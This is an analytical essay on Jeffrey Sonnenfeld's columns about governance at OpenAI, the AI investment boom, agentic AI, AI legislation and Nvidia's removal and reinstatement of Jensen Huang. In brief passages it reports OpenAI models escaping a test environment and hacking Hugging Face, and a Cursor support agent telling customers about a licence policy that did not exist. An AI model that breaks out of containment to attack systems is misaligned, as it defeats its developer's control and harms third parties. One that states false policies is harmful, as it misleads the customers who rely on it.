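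The directors lacked enough support to make their decision last. Microsoft was offering the staff jobs, and Skeet pointed out that Altman had also been arranging a deal that would let employees sell some of their shares. Many employees therefore had money at stake as well as loyalty. Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* that Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, felt "sick to his stomach" as investors pressed for Altman's return. Marcus had grounds for worry, because a board has much less control than its legal powers suggest if staff and investors can reverse its most important decision in five days.

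That weakness remains under OpenAI's new structure. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026), who campaigned over the reorganisation, pointed to a special class of share that lets the non-profit control the company's board even if it sells its 26 percent stake. The legal right to replace a chief executive is therefore secure, but staff can still threaten to leave.

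It is harder to judge whether the directors had good reason. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright to the board. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024). DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Murati and Sutskever had helped to document his conduct.

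If Toner is right, the complaint was serious by Sonnenfeld's own standards. In 2002 he had argued, with Enron as his main example, that a board cannot work when its chief executive controls what it knows. But Toner was a party to the dispute. Altman had quarrelled with her over a paper she wrote that seemed to criticise OpenAI's approach to safety and praise a competitor's, and Skeet thought she should have resigned before writing it. During the crisis, OpenAI told employees that the dismissal did not concern malfeasance or its financial or safety practices. The evidence shows that trust had broken down, but not whether a warning or closer supervision would have been enough. The full WilmerHale report might show whether either would have been.

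Few people have defended the directors' competence. In *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), governance specialists said the board was too small and inexperienced, and criticised it for acting without its chair, announcing the news on a Friday afternoon and surprising the investors. Jo-Ellen Pozner of Santa Clara University thought the directors might have made the right decision and still put the mission at risk by carrying it out so badly. Skeet, who supported the decision, also recognised that OpenAI could not do its work if most of its staff left.

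Toner said the directors had to act in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had found out. That explains why they did not warn him, but not why they stayed silent afterwards. When Murati and other executives demanded reasons, the directors were reluctant to give any, and the executives gave them thirty minutes to explain themselves, resign or lose the whole management team. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported Toner's claim that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her. Even so, the board had made Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would support its decision. In June 2026 Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted to bring Altman back.

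### Meta's hiring and the AI bubble

By 2025 Sonnenfeld was writing about how AI companies spent their money. That June Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work around pursuing "superintelligence", AI more capable than people, and put Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge. In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Goldman (2025) described this as a bet that capital, talent and computing power would guarantee victory. On 10 July Sonnenfeld and Tian (2025) replied in *Mark Zuckerberg splurging on AI talent doesn't mean Meta will catch up* that expensive hiring would not by itself allow Meta to catch up with its rivals.

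Their scepticism had some support. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's AI Dream Team Will Be Management Challenge of the Century* (2025) counted more than a dozen engineers who had left OpenAI for Meta, and cited research suggesting that a team with too many stars can perform worse. Sonnenfeld had made a similar point about boards, whose success he traced more to how directors treat one another than to their qualifications. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, and the next month LeCun announced that he was leaving. The cuts and his departure suggest a difficult reorganisation, but they don't show whether the new team built better models.

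Meta's directors could do little about the plan if they disliked it, because Zuckerberg controls 61 percent of the votes. He owns about 13 percent of the company, but its dual-class structure gives some shares more votes than others.

In October, Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025) questioned the finances of the whole AI industry in *Dizzying deal delirium*. They described a small group of companies that were investing in one another and buying one another's products. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a large user of those chips. OpenAI was to take a 10 percent stake in AMD, Nvidia's competitor. These were mostly plans for staged deals, not completed purchases, but the concern is still valid. When a supplier finances its customer, some of its sales depend on its own money, and investors cannot easily tell how much demand would exist without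 it.

The column describes three ways a bubble might burst. The first is contagion. OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, an average of $60 billion a year, but expected revenue of only $13 billion in 2025. If it could not pay, Oracle and the companies that depended on Oracle would suffer. The second is a failure of governance, such as fraud or an AI model "going rogue" and damaging markets or national security. The third is a technical advance that makes existing data centres unnecessary, much as better fibre-optic technology left many cables from the 1990s idle.

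The contagion argument is the best supported because it rests on actual contracts. The governance argument relies on FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed through fraud. It omits Altman's dismissal, which nearly caused a mass departure of staff from OpenAI, the company at the centre of all these deals. The column also cites an MIT study in which 95 percent of 52 organisations had earned nothing from their spending on generative AI. The sample is small, and the finding is weak evidence of what those organisations would earn later.

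Sonnenfeld and Henriques also drew on a poll from the June 2025 CEO summit. Sixty percent of the chief executives polled did not think hype had led to overinvestment in AI, while 40 percent worried that it had. In 2023 Sonnenfeld had objected when reporters built their stories on the 42 percent who thought AI could destroy humanity, but he built this column on a minority of about the same size.

Within about a week, the Bank of England and Jamie Dimon gave similar warnings, according to Fortune's headlines that month. On 18 November the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 500 points in morning trading as investors worried about AI stocks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). But spending kept rising. In December Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate of $390 billion in capital spending on AI for 2025, and more in 2026.

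By early December 2026 the chain of failures that Sonnenfeld and Henriques described had not happened, and the AI boom continued. They had given no date, so this does not prove them wrong, but it makes their forecast hard to test. Their prediction of a rogue model came closest to coming true. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

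## AI agents, regulation and the Nvidia board, 2026

In spring 2026 Sonnenfeld turned from how AI companies raise money to how ordinary companies use AI. Between 29 April and 7 May, he and CELI colleagues published four *Fortune* columns on agentic AI, covering jobs, data systems, governance and customers. Agentic AI systems carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, with limited human direction. A chatbot can draft a reply to a customer, while an agent can also look up the order, issue the refund and close the case. CELI's researchers had spent six months reading company documents and industry analyses, and had dozens of conversations with senior technology executives.

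### Jobs and customers

Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues argued in *AI won't kill your job* (2026) that companies adopting agents seldom dismiss many people. Instead, they stop hiring, because existing staff get more done and the company does not need to replace those who leave. About 13 percent of American employees leave voluntarily each year, so a company can shrink its workforce by 3 percent without dismissing anyone. This mostly hurts young people looking for a first job. The column cites a Stanford study in which early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent from late 2022.

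This explains how total employment can look healthy while graduates struggle, but the evidence does not isolate the effect of agents. The Stanford decline began before many companies used them, and the column lists economic uncertainty and later retirement as other causes. One of its main examples is C.H. Robinson, a freight company that handles about 29 percent more of one type of freight than in early 2019 with 30 percent fewer employees. Agents of this kind did not exist in 2019, so they cannot have caused the whole change.

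*Your trusted advocate or your rebellious Frankenstein* (Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues, 2026), the column on customers, opens with "Sam", a support agent at Cursor, which makes programming tools. In April 2025 Sam told users that their licences worked on only one device. Cursor had no such policy, and some customers cancelled. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors blame the agent's placement, and they distinguish three kinds of use. In direct use, the customer deals with the agent. In mediated use, the agent helps an employee, as when someone at the Mayo Clinic checks a caller's insurance while AI searches the patient's record. In background use, the agent plans routes or orders stock, and the customer sees only the result.

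They then ask whether the company can undo an error. They advise moving quickly if the agent is far from the customer and its errors are easy to reverse. If the agent is closer to the customer, they advise having an employee review its work. They advise companies that automated background work too fast to improve their monitoring before adding more. They advise waiting where an agent would deal directly with a customer and a mistake would be hard to undo, as in medical triage or a disputed insurance claim. The Mayo Clinic has more than 200 AI projects and still keeps people in charge of clinical decisions.

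The advice is sensible, but the column's figures are weak evidence of the harm from ignoring it. Complaints to the federal consumer finance regulator rose from about 770,000 to more than 1.5 million over two years, mostly at firms with high exposure to AI, but this does not show that AI handled the matters people complained about.

The same column praises LISA, an agent that Lennar uses to answer home buyers at any hour. It credits LISA with "significant overhead savings" but gives no figure, though the next sentence gives figures for a property manager. The column does not mention that Sonnenfeld is a paid director of Lennar.

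### A governance framework for agents

*Fortune* ran the 2 May column under the headline *Anthropic's most powerful AI model just exposed a crisis in corporate governance* (Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues, 2026). The model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave restricted access to a group that included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan, so that they could repair their systems first. Mythos is an odd introduction to the column's framework, which is for companies that use agents in everyday work, because Mythos was a case about what an AI developer should release.

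A company using the framework answers four questions before it deploys an agent and four more about how the work proceeds once the agent is running. The right-hand column below applies these questions to UPS's decision to use agents for customs clearance. In September 2025, the agents cleared 90 percent of its 112,000 daily customs packages without manual intervention. The answers in the column are not UPS's own account.

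| Variable | Question | Customs clearance at UPS |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Can people reconstruct how the agent decided? | Record the documents and rule behind each tariff code |
| Accountability | Who answers for an error, and how can people step in? | Name a manager who can stop the agent and correct a filing |
| Bias | Does the agent put some people at a systematic disadvantage? | Check whether it delays small shippers or certain countries more often |
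| Data privacy | How does the company protect what the agent reads and combines? | Limit access to customers' identities and the contents of cargo |
| Reversibility | Can the company undo a mistake? | It can amend a filing, but cannot always recover a delay or penalty |
| Scope of impact | Does an error stay in one transaction or spread? | One misread rule could affect thousands of packages |
| Regulation | How closely does the law prescribe the work? | Closely, since customs law sets what a filing must contain |
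| Governability | Does the work divide into steps that people can check? | Yes: read, classify, calculate duty, file |

The company then looks for the industry it most resembles. Banks face strict rules and their errors are hard to reverse, so they should extend the controls they already have. Hospitals should use agents for administration now and hold back on clinical decisions. Retailers face few rules and can refund most mistakes, so they can experiment freely. In logistics, one error can spread through a network, so the company has to build checks into the system.

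UPS belongs in the last group. It should log every action, validate each filing automatically before sending it, and have people check the most important decisions. At a 0.5 percent error rate, the figure Sonnenfeld and his co-authors use to illustrate freight tracking, UPS would make about 500 wrong filings a day. The column lists customs classification among the decisions that need a human check, yet it also presents UPS's 90 percent without manual intervention as a success. Both could be right if people review the difficult cases. UPS can use the framework to decide what to examine, but not how many packages a person should review, which depends on the actual error rate and the cost of each error.

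The framework also gives the board of directors no task, which is surprising in a column about corporate governance by a specialist in boards.

### A test for AI laws

In *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*, published on 15 May, Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026) propose assessing AI bills by first replacing "AI" with "software" and asking whether existing law would already deal with the harm. If it would, they say, the legislature need not act, and an official should publish guidance on how that law applies, as Connecticut's attorney general did in February 2026.

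If a bill passes, legislators next compare its costs and benefits. They consider how much harm it would prevent, how it would affect national security, whether it would drive innovation elsewhere, and whether it would favour large companies that can afford to comply. Last, they examine its design. A good law places the duty on whoever can prevent the harm, still works if people switch to freely available models, can be revised, and is enforced by an agency capable of doing so.

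Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques apply the test to current proposals. California's SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers report on catastrophic risks, partly passes, but they object that it regulates developers when most harm arises from how models are used. A federal ban on state AI laws fails because it would remove protections against harms such as AI-generated images of child abuse. Requiring government approval for the most advanced models also fails, but a narrower scheme limited to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction would pass.

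Sonnenfeld and his co-authors' premise that state AI laws form a patchwork is open to challenge. Their numbers are right, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, also count more than 1,200 state bills in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. But most bills on any subject die, as the Consumer Federation of America (2025) pointed out, so the number of bills is a poor measure of what companies must obey. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, found that 81 percent of the AI laws enacted in 2025 contained no mandates for private AI companies, and that a consensus was emerging among the states.

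Their claim that most harm comes from deployment faces a more serious objection. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal test. No customer had deployed them for that purpose, and only the developer could have prevented the incident. This strengthens the case for laws such as SB 53 that place duties on developers. It gives less support to compulsory approval before release, which could come too late to stop an accident in testing.

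A legislature could also too easily use the first step of the test as an excuse. Discrimination law already forbids employers to reject applicants because of race, whether a person or a program decides. But a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision will struggle to prove discrimination, so a disclosure rule may be necessary to make the older law work.

Marcus wrote in *US AI policy is a clumsy mess* that the aim was to get legislators to ask the right questions, not to favour particular bills. His own position is more interventionist than the column's: in 2023 he proposed to the Senate that the government vet models, and in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) he still wanted a federal AI agency. Congress has since moved closer to that view. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal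 bills that would let the government block dangerous models, one through a full licensing system. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

### When Machines Act

Sonnenfeld has also written a book on agents with David Siegel and Henriques, *When Machines Act* (Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques, 2027). As of early December 2026, a bookseller listed it for publication by MIT Press on 20 April 2027. The publisher describes it as a guide for the "disciplined middle", between people who promise a painless transformation and people who predict collapse. It is for executives deciding where to use agents, investors worried about circular financing, and policymakers. The book draws on what Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at CELI's forums. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors disclosed this in November 2026, after spending two weeks arguing that Huang should not run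 Nvidia.

### Nvidia removes and reinstates Huang

Huang had led Nvidia since co-founding it in 1993. In early November 2026 the press reported on his personal relationships, including one with the head of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian, citing CNN, wrote that American officials suspected the Megaspeed head of ties to Chinese intelligence. By 11 November Nvidia had lost $450 billion in market value, according to a Fortune headline. Huang resigned that day under pressure from the board, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive.

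On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that Huang had resigned over personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. He added that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (Kahl, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*). The next day he told employees that the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor".

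On 23 November Nvidia announced that its directors had voted unanimously to bring Huang back. The directors said they were "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor". Kahl dates the vote to 22 November and reports that President Trump called his own intervention "very important". According to Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian, the board acted before its outside investigators had finished.

Reuters and Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia chips had reached buyers in China, some of them military. Huang told Congress in early December that he had not known that chips were going to China through Megaspeed, or that its head might be working for Chinese intelligence. He also said he had not told the government about the relationship, which Hashim and colleagues say seems to violate his security clearance. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to Congress about whether he had counted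 the chips sent to Megaspeed. These remained accusations as of 4 December, when inquiries were continuing and senators were discussing subpoenas for Nvidia's directors.

### Sonnenfeld's argument about the board

Sonnenfeld published at least five columns on the affair in two weeks. On the day Huang resigned, Sonnenfeld and Tian warned in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (2026) that shareholders might sue the directors. They relied on the *Caremark* doctrine of Delaware law, under which directors can be liable if they make no honest effort to monitor the company's central risks, or knowingly ignore warnings. According to the column's summary, if the directors never asked Huang about the risk, "that is the Caremark problem." Shareholders rarely win such cases because they must show bad faith, not just poor oversight.

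That day's other column, *What Comes Next for NVIDIA* (Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques, 2026), listed the board's choices as removing Huang, forcing him to take a leave of absence, or letting him "off the hook". When supporters began calling for Huang's return, *Why Jensen Huang Should Not Be Reinstated as Nvidia's CEO* (Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian, 2026) opposed it and called the moment the defining test of a great company.

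*Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance* (Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques, 2026), also published on 17 November, blamed Huang's poor judgement and the "faulty character and faulty process" of the board's oversight for what had gone wrong. This is close to Sonnenfeld's view since 2002 that good boards differ from bad ones more in how directors behave than in their formal structure. The paper attacked both the technology executives who wanted Huang back and seemed to think a founder should not answer to a board, and the governance specialists who proposed structural reforms.

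Charles Elson of the University of Delaware hoped the affair would bring "a real reconsideration of the whole notion of dual-class stock". Sonnenfeld and his co-authors replied that Nvidia has only one class of shares. This shows that unequal votes did not cause the trouble at Nvidia, but the sentence they quote from Elson is about listed companies in general. There is a case for his hope, because if a board finds it this hard to part with a founder when shareholders have equal votes, it will find it harder when the founder can outvote it.

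Richard Leblanc of York University in Canada proposed an independent chair, the reform that Sonnenfeld had opposed at JPMorgan. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors objected that Nvidia already had an independent lead director, the lawyer Stephen Neal. A lead director usually has less authority than a chair, so having one does not settle the matter. Their argument gained more support later, when the board reversed itself even though Jones, its chair, was not the chief executive. A separate chair was not enough to hold the board to its decision, though one case cannot show that such a chair is useless.

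Process and structure are also harder to separate than the column suggests. When to call in investigators, and whether directors may vote before the investigators report, are matters of process, but they depend on who holds which powers. Sonnenfeld also has an interest in the question, since Lennar has both dual-class shares and a combined chair and chief executive.

Some of the column's confident claims held up for less than a week. Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques wrote that Nvidia's strong earnings proved "once and for all" that it could flourish without Huang, but the results covered a quarter that ended in October, while he was still in charge. They also wrote that Jones had definitely ruled out Huang's return.

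After the reversal, the law professor Jesse Fried defended the board in *Harvard Law professor* (Fried, 2026). His standard is that "governance should promote shareholder value", and investors did welcome Huang back. Tejal Patel disagreed in *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job* (Patel, 2026), whose summary reads "Investors can't price in a board that skips its job." Fried is right that directors must consider how losing an exceptional chief executive would harm the business. But a rise in the share price cannot show that Huang had been candid, and the investigators could have helped establish whether he had been. It would have been better to keep Kress in charge until they reported.

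### Sonnenfeld's earlier praise of Huang

Seventeen months before the resignation, Huang was the guest of honour at a CELI forum attended by 175 chief executives. Michael Dell, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Arvind Krishna of IBM presented him with the institute's Legend in Leadership award. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's success discredits 'stick to your knitting' leadership advice*, Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025) described how Huang had twice rebuilt Nvidia's business around new technology. They thought his most admirable quality was perhaps his humility, citing how he had thanked the presenters, called them his heroes and credited his colleagues.

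Sonnenfeld could consistently admire Huang's strategy in 2025 and condemn his conduct in 2026, because new information had come out. His praise for Huang's character is more awkward, because he and Henriques had based it on a public appearance at which almost anyone would be gracious. When Sonnenfeld later co-wrote columns accusing the directors of "idolatry" and "faulty character", he was criticising them for trusting a man he had held up as a model himself. If experienced observers can misjudge a chief executive this badly, a board needs safeguards that work even when its directors make the same mistake.

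### Comparing Huang with Altman

In their 23 November column, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian treat Altman as a returning founder but group Huang's case with dismissals for misconduct or dishonesty, even though the boards in the two cases gave similar reasons for acting. Those dismissals include Mark Hurd's at HP, over expense reports that concealed a relationship, and Harry Stonecipher's at Boeing, over an affair that broke the company's code of conduct.

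| | Altman at OpenAI, 2023 | Huang at Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board's stated reason | Not "consistently candid" | Personal conduct and a "lack of candor" |
| Time out of office | Five days | Twelve days |
| Who pressed for his return | Employees and investors | Technology executives and, by his own account, President Trump |
| Directors who removed him | Most left the board | The same directors reinstated him |
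| Outside investigation | Reported about four months after his return | Unfinished when he returned |
| Whom the directors served | The non-profit's mission | Shareholders |

Dishonesty therefore cannot distinguish Altman's case from Huang's. By Helen Toner's account, Altman withheld information about OpenAI's own products and finances, which a board needs at least as much as information about a chief executive's private life. Huang's relationship with the head of a customer also mattered to the board, because it raised security concerns and a possible conflict of interest. The unfinished investigation cannot distinguish the cases either, because Altman also returned to work before the lawyers reported.

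There are better reasons to judge Nvidia's board more harshly than OpenAI's. Nvidia's directors reversed their judgment of one man within a week, whereas at OpenAI new directors replaced most of those who had lost trust in Altman. The national security allegations also gave Nvidia's directors more reason to wait. And OpenAI kept Altman off its board until the review was complete.
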